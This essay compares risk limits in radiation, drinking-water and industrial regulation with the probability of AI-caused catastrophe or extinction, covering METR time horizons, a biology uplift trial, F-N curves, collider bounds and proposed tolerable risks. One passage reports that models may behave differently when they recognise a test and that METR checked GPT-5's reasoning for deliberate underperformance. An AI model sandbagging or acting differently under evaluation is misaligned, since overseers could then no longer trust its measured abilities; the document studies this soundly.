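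One reason is that developers learn to get more from the same amount of compute. Suppose the compute needed for a given level of ability halves every year. After three years, a developer could match a model at the European threshold with an eighth of the compute, so the new model would fall well below that threshold. By contrast, the harm from a millisievert of radiation does not increase as reactors improve.

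Koessler and colleagues consider measured capabilities a better proxy for risk than compute. The best-known measure of general ability is probably METR's *time horizon*. METR records how long skilled people take to complete a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then gives the same tasks to AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that it completes with 50% success. The best models had a time horizon of about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models had reached up to 27 hours by November 2026 and that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, which is about tenfold growth in a year.

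The same progress makes models harder to measure. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the latest models could already complete most of METR's tasks by January 2026, so METR needed longer ones, which also take people more time to complete. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* gives the example of 50 new 32-hour tasks. Having two specialists complete each one would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than a million dollars.

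Tasks without an automatically checkable answer are also difficult to score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI and that its staff considered none of the results useful. Unlike a water sample, a model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes how METR used AI to review the reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5 for signs of deliberate underperformance.

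Even when a time horizon is measured accurately, equal increases in it need not be equal increases in ability, whereas an extra millisievert is always the same amount of radiation. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. It was therefore much easier for AI to progress from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

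The horizon also depends on who the human testers were and how METR treats their failures. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under different assumptions, but the horizons were less stable. A systematic error as large as the differences between human testers would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

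The problem extends beyond METR. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI has no scale on which each unit marks an equal improvement, the way each degree Celsius marks an equal rise in temperature. Test scores can usually rank models, but they can't show how much better one is than another. On a test of making scientific breakthroughs, for instance, going from never succeeding to occasionally succeeding would matter far more than any later improvement in the success rate.

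A ranking might be enough for some surrogate limits. If a higher score always means more danger, a regulator can forbid scores above a certain level without knowing exactly how the danger grows. But the regulator still has to choose that level, and a ranking gives no reason to set it at 20 hours rather than 200.

Tests may also be a poor guide to what a model can do outside them. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons inferred from benchmark scores with figures from OpenAI and Google on their own internal work. At a success rate of 80%, the inferred horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam attributes the gap to the messiness of real work. Taking over a power grid or releasing a pathogen would presumably be messy too, so a long horizon on tidy tasks may overstate the present danger, though the gap may not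 last.

### A trial with novices

Human-uplift trials come closer to measuring danger because they test what people can do with AI's help. Researchers randomly assign people to work with or without AI, give them the same task and compare the results. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a biology laboratory. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with no filters to block dangerous requests.

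AI made no significant difference to the main result. Four of the 77 participants with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). So few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. It had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success.

Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI raised the chance of success on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. Participants with AI also tended to get further through the steps of each task, even when they did not finish. The trial therefore supports a modest benefit better than no benefit, and it is fairly strong evidence against a large average benefit from those models for people with this little experience.

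Experts and superforecasters had predicted that 27% of participants with AI would succeed and 12% of those without. They overestimated how much AI would help beginners in the laboratory, whereas forecasters in the earlier tournament had underestimated its progress in mathematics. The models already outperformed experts on some written biology tests, but Hong and colleagues suggest that beginners may not know what to ask or may not recognise a wrong answer. Both groups of participants rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

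In this trial, the amount of AI use, an obvious thing for a regulator to measure, did not predict success at growing cells, the only task on which enough participants succeeded to check. Hong and colleagues take this as evidence against "a simple dose-response relationship" between access to AI and success.

The models in the trial are now well over a year old, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate. Anthropic has since become more worried about newer models. In its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September 2026, it treats that model as having reached the lower of two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, which concerns weapons that already exist. In November it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher threshold, for novel weapons. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, but doubted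 that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability. Both thresholds are *capability thresholds*, levels of ability that trigger added safeguards or a halt, so a model can be above or below one without anyone having estimated the probability of an attack.

### The missing function

Even a precise result from an uplift trial would not give the probability of a catastrophe. Suppose AI makes a beginner 1.4 times as likely to succeed in building a biological weapon. If the chance without AI is one in a million per attempt, AI adds 0.4 in a million. If it is one in 1,000, AI adds 0.4 in 1,000, a thousand times as much. To estimate the probability of a catastrophe, a regulator would also need to know how many people will try, whether the weapon would work and how far a disease would spread. The scenario models of cyberattacks use expert judgement for such unknowns, and they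 do not cover events that kill everyone.

Researchers have no agreed way to convert a model's score into a probability of catastrophe. Two of them could accept every figure METR publishes and still disagree by a factor of a thousand about the risk from a model with a 27-hour horizon. More accurate measurements would not narrow that disagreement, which is about how much risk a given score implies. The former ExxonMobil engineer who wrote for MIRI describes the same gap, noting that safety engineers usually have years of data and detailed models of what causes accidents, while AI companies have benchmarks.

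Radiation and water regulators also do not know exactly how risk varies with dose at the low doses that matter, but they extrapolate downwards from doses at which people or animals visibly developed cancer. The risk at a small dose is very unlikely to exceed the risk at a large one, so they have an upper limit even if their curve is badly wrong. AI researchers have to extrapolate upwards, from models that have not caused a catastrophe to more capable ones that might, and their data set no upper limit on the risk below 100%.

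Regulators might eventually estimate such a function for smaller harms. If companies reported how often criminals succeed when using models of different ability levels, researchers could plot successful attacks against the models' test scores, much as they plot cancers against dose. The curve would apply to fraud or ransomware, but researchers could not extrapolate it to human extinction as confidently as they extrapolate the curve for asteroids.

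Regulators can also set surrogate limits before they know the function that would justify them. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, American radiation limits rested on implicit judgements about health until 1991. In that year it first derived the worker limit from an estimate of cancer risk, choosing a dose at which a worker's chance of dying from the radiation would be about the same as the risk of death in other industries. A government could likewise choose a maximum training compute or time horizon by judgement and have inspectors enforce it. But until someone finds the function, nobody could say whether that limit allowed a one in a million or a one in ten chance of catastrophe.

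## Risk to exposed individuals and risk to everyone at once

Limits on radiation dose and on contaminant concentrations in drinking water restrict *individual risk*, the probability that a specified or typical exposed person is harmed in a given period. The public radiation limit, for example, caps the dose each person may receive in a year, regardless of how many people are exposed. *Societal risk* is the probability of accidents that kill many people at once, expressed as a function of the number killed.

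Suppose a chemical plant has a one in 100,000 chance each year of an explosion that would kill everyone within a kilometre. If one couple lives within that kilometre, each has an individual risk of one in 100,000 a year. If a developer then builds homes there for 5,000 people, every resident has the same individual risk, but the explosion would kill thousands of people instead of two.

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates industrial risks, has criteria for both kinds of risk. Its *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* proposes treating the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people at a major industrial site as intolerable if the estimated frequency is above one in 5,000 a year. It also says that the upper limits for individuals "rarely bite", partly because concerns about the effect on society often matter far more.

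### Exposed people and victims

Regulators can often identify the people exposed to a risk without being able to identify its victims. A nuclear worker wears a badge that records their dose, a water company knows which households it supplies, and an airline has a list of passengers. After a crash, the airline can also use its list to identify the dead. But if a million people each receive 1 mSv of radiation, no doctor could tell the 55 predicted extra cancers from the roughly 200,000 other cancers in the group.

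The exposed person is sometimes hypothetical too. Members of the public do not wear radiation badges, so assessors estimate their doses from the radioactivity in air, water and food and from people's habits. They do this for a *representative person*. ICRPaedia's *Representative person* (2019) defines this as someone whose dose is representative of the most highly exposed people in a group, leaving out extreme habits. A consultation draft, ICRP's *Assessing Dose of the Representative Individual for the Purpose of Radiation Protection* (2005), explains how to construct one. Someone at the 95th percentile eats about three times the average amount of many staple foods, so an assessor might assume that the representative person near a nuclear plant eats three times as much local fish as the average resident. Assuming the extreme for every habit at once would describe somebody who probably does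 not exist. If the assessor calculates a range of doses, the draft's criterion is that a person picked at random should have less than about a 5% chance of exceeding the cap for that source, which allows for the possibility that a few real people exceed it.

WHO's calculations also use a hypothetical adult, who drinks the same water for 70 years. Similarly, HSE assesses many workplace chemicals for a healthy worker exposed for exactly forty hours a week. One advantage of using a hypothetical person is that an employer cannot meet the limit just by rotating its workers. If ten people take equal turns at a job with a one in 1,000 yearly risk of death, each has a risk of only about one in 10,000, but the expected number of deaths is the same.

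Viscusi, in *Risk Equity*, argues that concern about hypothetical individual risks leads to inefficient policies, and that governments would save more lives by equalising the cost per life saved. Money spent protecting an imaginary resident at a plant's fence, where nobody lives, cannot be spent on ambulances.

For a catastrophe that would affect the whole population, regulators can use anyone alive as the representative person, but they cannot find anyone who is not exposed.

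### Using an exposed group

When only some people are exposed, regulators can set different limits for different groups. HSE's *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988, later revised) observed that a risk of death of about one in 1,000 a year is the most that large groups of British workers ordinarily accept. It set this as the limit for workers and made the limit for the public ten times lower.

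Workers can in principle refuse a dangerous job or demand more pay for it, but people who live near a plant did not choose the risk. People accept far greater risks for their own benefit than they let others impose on them. HSE estimates that solo rock climbing for five hours every weekend carries a risk of about one in 100 a year, a hundred times its limit for the public.

Researchers can also compare exposed people with others, as they have done with nuclear workers who received different doses. Those who profit from an activity can compensate the people it harms. Compensation is simplest after a plane crash, when everyone knows who died and why. It is much harder for low doses of radiation. In the example above, if one of the million exposed people developed cancer, the chance that the radiation caused it would be only about one in 3,600.

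Insurance spreads the cost further. A reactor accident could cost far more than its operator owns, and a company that would go bankrupt either way gains nothing from reducing the damage from $50 billion to $20 billion. An essay on the blog aashishreddy describes how the US Price-Anderson Act dealt with this problem. Reactor operators had to buy as much private insurance as they could get, and all of them would have to pay extra premiums after a major accident at any plant, which gave each operator a reason to care about safety at the others. The insurers sent engineers to inspect plants, and the government would cover losses too large for this pooled insurance. This arrangement works only if the insurers, the other operators and the government survive the accident.

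### Two worlds with the same individual risk

Two hypothetical worlds each have 8.2 billion people, about the Earth's present population. In world A, each person has an independent one in a million chance of dying from some hazard each year. In world B, the hazard has a one in a million chance each year of killing everybody, and otherwise kills nobody. In both worlds, each person's risk of dying from the hazard is one in a million a year, and the expected number of deaths is 8,200 a year.

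In world A, about 8,200 people die every year, and chance rarely moves the total by more than 200. If the risk doubled, officials would probably notice within a week, because about 310 people would have died instead of the usual 160. Investigators could compare the victims with the survivors, and a country could ban the hazard and see whether fewer of its people died.

In world B, almost every year passes without a death. If the risk were a hundred times higher, a century without a catastrophe would still be 99% likely. A clean record is therefore weak evidence of how large the risk is, even before allowing for the observation selection effect. People in a country that banned the hazard would still die if another country's hazard killed everyone.

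World A produces such good data only if people can recognise that the hazard caused the deaths. Roughly 60 million people die each year from all causes. If the hazard caused ordinary-looking cancers, 8,200 extra deaths would be almost impossible to detect in that total. People in world A would then face much the same problem as regulators of low-dose radiation, but the survivors could still improve their methods.

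Insurance could cover the risk in world A but not in world B. If everyone insured their life for $1 million, the fair premium in both worlds would be $1 a year. Insurers in world A would collect $8.2 billion a year and pay out about as much. In world B they would owe nothing unless everyone died, and then they would owe $8.2 quadrillion with no one left to pay or receive it. A government could still charge companies in advance for the risk they impose, but it would need to know the probability to set the charge, and it could not use the money to compensate anyone afterwards.

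A regulator who checks only individual risk cannot distinguish these worlds. In both, each person's risk is one in a million a year, the level below which HSE regards a risk as broadly acceptable. Limiting individual risk to that level also limits the probability of a catastrophe that kills everyone, because such a catastrophe would kill each person. But that probability could still be as high as one in a million a year, which is exactly the risk in world B.

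*Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (Rheinberger and Treich, 2016) defines a risk as more catastrophic when its possible death tolls are more spread out around the same average. The standard deviation, which measures that spread, is about 91 deaths a year in world A and 8.2 million in world B.

Most real hazards are somewhere between these extremes, and people often do not know where. Blanchet, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Equity and Aggregate Ambiguity*, give the example of three buildings in an earthquake zone. A planner can protect two completely and leave the third certain to collapse, so exactly one falls. Dividing the same resources equally gives each building a one in three chance of collapsing. The average is still one, but all three might fall together or none might, depending on geology that is difficult to assess. Blanchet and colleagues prove that, in models of this kind, making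 individual risks more equal always makes the distribution of the total more uncertain. Even if an AI system were known to expose everyone to the same risk, the number of people who might die at once would therefore remain uncertain.

### Whether dying together is worse

Standard cost-benefit analysis multiplies the expected number of deaths by a value per life, so it treats worlds A and B as equally bad. Many people would disagree, but some might think A is worse and others B.

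The economist Thomas Schelling gave a reason to prefer that people share a fate. Suppose a family of four must fly, and one of the four available aircraft is defective, though nobody knows which. Each person has a one in four chance of boarding it whether they travel together or apart. If each takes a different aircraft, one of them will be on the defective one and the other three will grieve. If they travel together, they have a three in four chance of all avoiding it, and otherwise none of them is left to grieve.

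Surveys mostly suggest that people do not consider deaths in a single accident worse than the same number in separate accidents. In one survey, 67% of 222 people thought 25 to 30 deaths in separate accidents on the London Underground were worse than the same number in a single accident, and only 20% thought the single accident was worse. Rheinberger and Treich review many such studies and find more evidence against an aversion to catastrophe than for it. But most of the questions concerned fewer than 1,000 deaths, so they are weak evidence about what people think of extinction.

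People's dislike of condemning particular individuals may be part of the explanation. Keeney's *Equity and Public Risk* (1980) showed that a preference for equal individual risks conflicts with aversion to catastrophe. Sacrificing one person in a group of 100 causes exactly one death, while giving each of the 100 an independent 1% risk is fairer but could kill several. In one survey, 100 of 118 people approved of the sacrifice, but in a later one, 42 of 53 preferred to share the risk. *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World* points out that Keeney assumed independent risks, which limits how far the result applies to real catastrophes.

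The American president and vice-president avoid flying together because the country would be worse off losing both at once. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003), which discusses particle colliders, the physicist Adrian Kent argues more generally that a society should regard N deaths together as at least N times as bad as one. The upper bound on the risk that the American collider would kill everyone was two in a billion a year. Over a ten-year run, that is one in 50 million, or 120 expected deaths with six billion people alive. Kent thinks no government would have approved an experiment certain to kill 120 people, so this bound alone should not have reassured anyone. The head of a European safety panel called multiplying the probability by the world's population "absurd". Someone who only counts expected deaths would reach Kent's conclusion too, without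 any special aversion to catastrophe.

The examples of the family and the president both depend on what happens to the people left behind. Few people would prefer world B's single catastrophe to the scattered deaths in world A, even though it leaves nobody to grieve. This suggests that something besides bereavement matters, most likely the loss of the future. Kent asks whether killing everyone would be far worse than killing almost everyone. If humanity could otherwise survive for another billion years at about its present size, Kent estimates that extinction would prevent some 10¹⁷ lives, about ten million times the number of people alive. If those lives count, the expected losses in worlds A and B are no longer equal, and even someone who is indifferent to whether deaths are scattered or simultaneous should consider world B millions of times worse.

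A critic can reply that people who never exist lose nothing, and Kent concedes that it is hard to say who would suffer this loss. But world B is also worse for a reason unrelated to future generations. Its people would have no deaths to learn from until it was too late, while people in world A can learn from deaths as they happen. If people in world A halved the risk at the end of every decade, about 164,000 of them would die in a century instead of 820,000.

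### Who is exposed to AI catastrophe

An AI catastrophe lacks an identifiable exposed group only if it threatens the whole population. An AI-assisted attack on a power grid would mainly affect that grid's customers. A regulator could define a representative person, perhaps a patient who depends on an electric ventilator at home, and other regions could serve as a comparison and send help. An engineered epidemic is less clear because it could begin in one city and spread to others in ways that are hard to predict.

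Insurance could also cover some of these disasters, though insurers would have no accident record to use in setting premiums. The essay on Price-Anderson adds that it can be hard to prove a model caused an attack when several people acted in between, and suggests that governments would have to cover losses as large as those from an engineered pandemic.

HSE gives the example of a dam, which endangers the people nearby while people further away enjoy many of the benefits. A whole-population catastrophe would endanger everyone equally, but people may still not share the benefits of taking that risk equally. An investor in an AI company and a farmer without internet access would have the same chance of dying in the catastrophe, but the investor is much more likely to become rich if all goes well. The company's employees, like nuclear workers, choose their work and are paid for it. But a higher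 risk limit for them would be meaningless, because they could not take a greater risk of whole-population catastrophe without imposing it on everyone else.

Nobody can avoid such a risk by changing jobs or moving house, so consent would have to come through governments. HSE leaves it to Parliament and the public to weigh the benefits of nuclear power against its risks. But Parliament cannot consent for people in other countries, or prevent other countries from endangering Britain. HSE acknowledged that an accident at some French reactors could affect southern Britain. It could not include those reactors in its calculations, and described the risk from them as one that "exists and is accepted". Similarly, every country without a frontier AI developer would be exposed to the risk of a whole-population catastrophe from AI developed abroad.

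## What the sector levels would imply for a catastrophe that kills everyone

Anyone who applies a sector risk level to a catastrophe that kills everyone has to decide how the tolerable probability should change as the number of deaths rises from a few to 8.2 billion. The most careful attempt to do this concerns the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven in the United States. Some people feared the collider would destroy the Earth.

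### The bound on the collider

The fear was that RHIC might create a "killer strangelet", a negatively charged lump of strange matter. Strange matter is a hypothetical substance containing a kind of quark that ordinary atoms lack. The lump would attract and absorb atomic nuclei, growing until it had consumed the planet. Physicists had convincing theoretical reasons to think this could not happen, but they also looked for evidence in space, where cosmic rays cause similar collisions. If those collisions produced killer strangelets, astronomers should see more exploding stars than they do. A European group used this reasoning to derive its bound of 2 in 100 million over the collider's ten-year life.

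Kent notes that a typical American runs about the same risk of dying in a shark attack in a given year. The European group called its bound "safe and stringent". Kent objects that it allowed 120 expected deaths, more than any government would knowingly have accepted. His objection also depends on the premise that a bound is reassuring only if people would still go ahead knowing that the risk was equal to the bound. The physicists therefore needed either a lower bound or a further argument.

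Kent did not claim that the true risk was this high, and if current theory is right, it is zero. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) applies the same arithmetic to AI, reasoning that mathematicians who cut the probability of extinction by 0.1% would save more than eight million lives in expectation.

The physicists made some plain mistakes about their own bounds. The European group wrote that RHIC could safely run for 500 million years. At a risk of 2 in 100 million per ten-year run, the chance of destroying the Earth over those 50 million runs would be 63%. An American panel derived other bounds from the survival of the Moon, which cosmic rays also hit. It said a bound of about 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error", although this allowed 600,000 expected deaths. After Kent's criticism, the panel removed such descriptions and declined to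 say what bound would be acceptable. As far as Kent knew, Brookhaven never asked the government to reauthorise the experiment on the basis of the revised report.

The panel's bounds were also weaker than they looked. Each was the risk at which cosmic rays would have produced, on average, about one dangerous strangelet on the Moon in its lifetime. At that rate, the Moon would still have had a 37% chance of surviving, so a bound with 95% confidence would be three times as high.

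### From nuclear waste to the whole world

Kent then worked out what probability of catastrophe would be consistent with British policy on nuclear waste. The National Radiological Protection Board, which advised on radiation safety, required the yearly risk of serious harm from a waste facility to be below one in 100,000. It wanted operators to keep reducing the risk until it was below one in a million. These figures applied to the most exposed people, a group of between a few and a few hundred. Kent took the policy to mean that a one in a million chance per year of killing about five people is the most that Britain would accept. Keeping the expected number of deaths the same for six billion people gives

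10⁻⁶ × 5 ÷ (6 × 10⁹) ≈ 10⁻¹⁵ per year,

or one in a million billion. Kent regards even this as too lenient, because it ignores future generations. Extinction would prevent about ten million times as many lives as it ended, on Kent's estimate, and counting them lowers the limit to 10⁻²² per year.

The step from the waste policy to 10⁻¹⁵ is weaker than the argument about 120 deaths. The Board's figures limit individual risk, so they are the same for a group of five as for a group of 300. With 300 people, Kent's method would give 5 × 10⁻¹⁴, sixty times the result for five. The policy also barely covers expected deaths outside the group. If a million people further away each had a risk of one in 100 million per year, they would add 0.01 expected deaths a year, two thousand times as many as the five people closest to the facility. If the Board's target is read literally, as a limit on each person's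 risk, a catastrophe that kills everyone would meet it at a probability of one in a million per year, which is a billion times the 10⁻¹⁵ derived from the same policy.

The 10⁻²² figure has a similar difficulty. Kent points out that the Board wanted future people to be protected at least as well as people are now. But the Board was thinking of people who will live near buried waste, and one can want to protect them without believing it is a loss if some possible people never exist.

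### Objections and the asteroid test

Kent's limits leave out the benefits of taking the risk, and Kent accepts that this criticism is partly fair. It does not affect the argument about 120 deaths, since a government that refused to sacrifice 120 people for RHIC would already have considered what physics might gain. It does affect the 10⁻¹⁵ limit, because RHIC may well have had a better chance than that of leading to a discovery that would save a great many lives. But the physicists had told the public that the risk was negligible, and benefits can only justify a risk, not make it negligible.

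Others complained that limits this strict are unworkable and would stop much ordinary activity as well as collider experiments. Kent answered that regulators already use bounds of one in a million, that more research before RHIC started could almost certainly have lowered its bounds, and that a policy which proved impossible to apply could be changed. His answer seems too optimistic for a limit of 10⁻¹⁵. Kent's *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* (2000) shows that even the existing bounds needed many assumptions. RHIC collides gold nuclei, while the panel's bounds relied on collisions involving the Moon's iron. If only collisions between nuclei as heavy as gold are dangerous, the Moon's survival sets no useful bound. To establish 10⁻¹⁵ this way, a physicist would have to be almost that certain of every assumption, and Ord and colleagues' point about flawed arguments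 suggests that nobody can be. In practice, a regulator who enforced 10⁻¹⁵ would have to ban any activity that someone could coherently describe as leading to catastrophe.

A more lenient rule compares new risks with natural ones. Kent cites an estimate that an asteroid ten kilometres across hits the Earth about once in 100 million years, and allows another factor of ten for the possibility that some people would survive. Under the *asteroid test*, an artificial extinction risk is acceptable if it is below about one in a billion per year. Several people involved in collider policy discussed the test as a possible justification for RHIC. (The value happens to equal aviation's, but aviation's is per flight-hour and for a single failure condition.)

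Kent rejects the test, though he admits that many thoughtful people find it reasonable. He argues that almost everyone alive today will die within 120 years, yet nobody would excuse an industry that killed 10,000 unwilling people a year because it barely changed the total. People could also learn to deflect asteroids, so the natural risk is not entirely unavoidable. Kent argues persuasively that a natural risk does not justify an artificial one. The test may still be useful for judging scale, because humanity has always lived with the asteroid risk, and a much smaller additional risk would hardly change its prospects.

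Compton's limit of three in a million for the first atomic bomb test, the only one a scientist is reported to have set for a real project, was far higher. It comes from an interview that the writer Pearl Buck published in 1959, in which Compton reportedly added that the calculated chance was slightly less. With some 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, three in a million meant about 7,000 expected deaths. The origin of the calculated chance is unclear. The physicists who studied whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere concluded that it was unreasonable to expect this, and gave no probability. In 2000 Kent asked Hans Bethe, a leading physicist on the project, about the figure. Bethe replied through a colleague that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and that it was "far, far too large".

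Bethe's answer is about the estimated risk, but Compton may still have meant the limit on the risk he would accept. Kent infers that he did, because Compton never corrected the interview. If so, the risk Compton accepted for a war effort was three thousand times the asteroid test's yearly limit. Kent wanted society to agree on acceptable limits before such experiments, so that the limits would not depend on the personal standards of whichever scientists were asked.

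### Extending the official curves

Some regulators have rules for how the tolerable frequency of an accident should fall as the death toll rises. They use an *F-N curve*, a graph of how often accidents killing N or more people occur or are allowed to occur. An analyst draws one curve for a particular plant and compares it with a limit line, which typically has the form

F = C ÷ N^α.

Here F is the highest tolerable frequency per year of accidents that kill at least N people. TU Delft's *Safety Standards* calls α the slope and C the base point, which is the frequency allowed for accidents with one or more deaths. With a slope of 1, which *Flood risk evaluation* describes as risk-neutral, an accident that kills ten times as many people has to be ten times rarer. With a slope of 2, it has to be a hundred times rarer, which reflects public aversion to large accidents.

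Suppose C is one in 100 and the slope is 1. A plant where accidents that kill at least one person are expected once every 200 years, and accidents that kill at least ten once every 2,000 years, is below the line at both points. If accidents that kill at least a hundred are expected once every 5,000 years, the plant fails, because the line allows them only once every 10,000 years.

Britain's line comes from the HSE criterion that an accident killing 50 or more people should happen no more than once in 5,000 years. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, a since-withdrawn guide for inspectors of major chemical sites, treats that criterion as one point on a line with a slope of 1, which makes C one in 100. According to *Flood risk evaluation*, the Dutch criterion for an industrial installation has a C of one in 1,000 and a slope of 2. The table extends both lines to the current world population.

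| Deaths (N or more) | British line, 0.01 ÷ N | Dutch line, 0.001 ÷ N² |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 1,000 per year | 1 in 100,000 per year |
| 50 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 2.5 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in a billion |
| 1 million | 1 in 100 million | 10⁻¹⁵ |
| 8.2 billion | 1.2 × 10⁻¹² | 1.5 × 10⁻²³ |

The Dutch line is a hundred times stricter for an accident that kills ten people and 82 billion times stricter for one that kills everyone, and almost all of the latter difference comes from its steeper slope. Its limit for an accident that kills everyone is 1.5 × 10⁻²³ per year, or one event in about five trillion times the age of the universe.

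Nobody designed either line for a catastrophe that kills everyone. HSE based its criterion on the industrial installations at Canvey Island on the Thames. After improvements there and discussion in Parliament, ministers judged the risk to be just tolerable. HSE says the criterion applies directly only to major industrial installations and may not be valid for a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium. Human extinction differs from an accident at a chemical plant much more than a burst dam does, and extending the line from 50 deaths to 8.2 billion multiplies the death toll by 164 million.

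Regulators also disagree about the slope for ordinary accidents. The inspectors' guidance says that research had cast doubt on giving extra weight to large death tolls, and that using the expected number of deaths is preferable. *How safe is safe enough?* points out that practice differs even within the Netherlands, where industrial policy gives large accidents extra weight but cost-benefit analysis of flood defences counts every death equally.

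### Nineteen orders of magnitude

The most lenient approach is to apply a limit on individual risk, unchanged, to the probability of a catastrophe that kills everyone. Using HSE's figures, the upper limit would be one in 10,000 per year, and one in a million per year would be broadly acceptable. At one in 10,000 per year, humanity would have about a 1% chance of dying out within a century.

HSE's reasons for calling an annual risk of one in a million low do not easily apply to human extinction. People already face a risk of death of about one in 100 a year, averaged over a lifetime, so one in a million adds only a ten-thousandth to it. TU Delft calculates that constant exposure to this extra risk would shorten an average life by about a day. But humanity does not face a one in 100 chance of extinction each year from natural causes. If asteroids give it a background risk of about one in a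 billion a year, one in a million is a thousand times that background. Adding only a ten-thousandth to the background, as in HSE's case, would mean a risk of 10⁻¹³ a year.

| Rule | Highest tolerable probability per year | Judgement behind it |
|---|---|---|
| HSE's public limit, unchanged | 10⁻⁴ | Only each person's own risk matters |
| HSE's broadly acceptable level, unchanged | 10⁻⁶ | The same, with a stricter limit |
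| Asteroid test | 10⁻⁹ | A new risk may be as large as a natural one |
| British F-N line | 10⁻¹² | Twice the deaths must be half as likely |
| Kent, people alive now | 10⁻¹⁵ | The same, with a stricter starting point |
| Kent, future generations included | 10⁻²² | Lives that never begin count as losses |
| Dutch F-N line | 10⁻²³ | Twice the deaths must be a quarter as likely |

The limits span about nineteen orders of magnitude. Better evidence about AI would not narrow this range, because every row is for the same event, in which everyone dies. The limits differ depending on whether it is worse for people to die together, whether future generations count, and which existing practice is the right starting point. These are mostly ethical questions. Someone who says that AI should simply meet the standards of other industries has not yet answered them, and can get almost any limit by choosing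 the industry and the rule.

The range of limits matters less if the actual risk is high. Hubinger's estimate averages about 1% a year, a hundred times the most lenient limit in the table. The median superforecaster's estimate averages about 0.005% a year, which meets HSE's public limit but is fifty times its broadly acceptable level and fails every stricter limit. Anyone who accepts either estimate can therefore conclude that AI fails nearly all of these limits without choosing one of them. The choice matters to someone who thinks the risk is one in a billion, or to a developer trying to show that it is.

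### Numbers proposed for AI

The best-known proposal comes from Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI. In an interview with Whitworth (2025), *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks*, Russell takes one in ten million per year as an acceptable risk of a nuclear meltdown. He reasons that an acceptable chance of extinction must then be between one in 100 million and one in a billion, and concludes that current AI systems are "100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow". That ratio is right if the risk is about 0.1% a year, which is roughly a 10% chance of extinction spread over a century.

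Russell gave a similar figure in December 2025, in pre-trial testimony for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. According to PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI*, he said that people would accept something "closer to 1 in 100 million per year", and that the risk should be no worse than background risks such as asteroids. NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* (2026) reports that the judge ruled out testimony about extinction, so the jury was not to hear this argument.

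Russell's number does not really follow from the comparison with a meltdown. If a meltdown would kill 1,000 people, keeping expected deaths constant would make the limit for extinction about eight million times stricter, or roughly 10⁻¹⁴ per year. Russell makes it only ten to a hundred times stricter. The meltdown figure also varies. Koch, in *The men who made AI think it might kill us all*, gives it as one in a million, with the same one in 100 million for extinction. Russell's number is better understood as a version of the asteroid test, with the same weakness that Kent identified. It is still a strict demand. Russell concedes in Handelsblatt's *Es ist Zeit, den CEO loszuwerden* (2026) that "safe" is much harder to define for AI than for an aircraft.

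AI companies have mostly avoided such numbers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found no explicit risk tolerance in one developer's framework, and recommended stating the maximum acceptable risk as a probability and a severity. Ziosi and colleagues report that many developers instead consider *marginal risk*, the difference in risk from a baseline, and that they choose different baselines. This resembles the asteroid test, except that the baseline can rise. If ten successive models each add 10% to the existing risk, every developer can call its own contribution small, but the total risk grows to 2.6 times its original level.

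### Arguments from large benefits

All the limits so far come from rules that put little or no explicit value on what people gain by taking the risk. Axios notes that almost nobody would tolerate a one in ten chance of disaster from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor. But patients do accept risks like that from surgery if they will otherwise die. Fortune (2026) reported Russell's warning that the AI race is a game of Russian roulette with humanity. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) responds to that comparison by arguing that developing superintelligence is more like risky surgery for a fatal condition, in this case ageing and disease. About 170,000 people die every day, and a successful superintelligence might prevent most of those deaths.

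Bostrom's simplest model compares life expectancies. Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development* explains that if AI reduced everyone's death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old, people would live about 1,400 years on average. If people alive now would otherwise live another 40 years, launching superintelligence with a probability p of killing everyone raises their life expectancy when

(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40,

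which is true for any p below about 97%.

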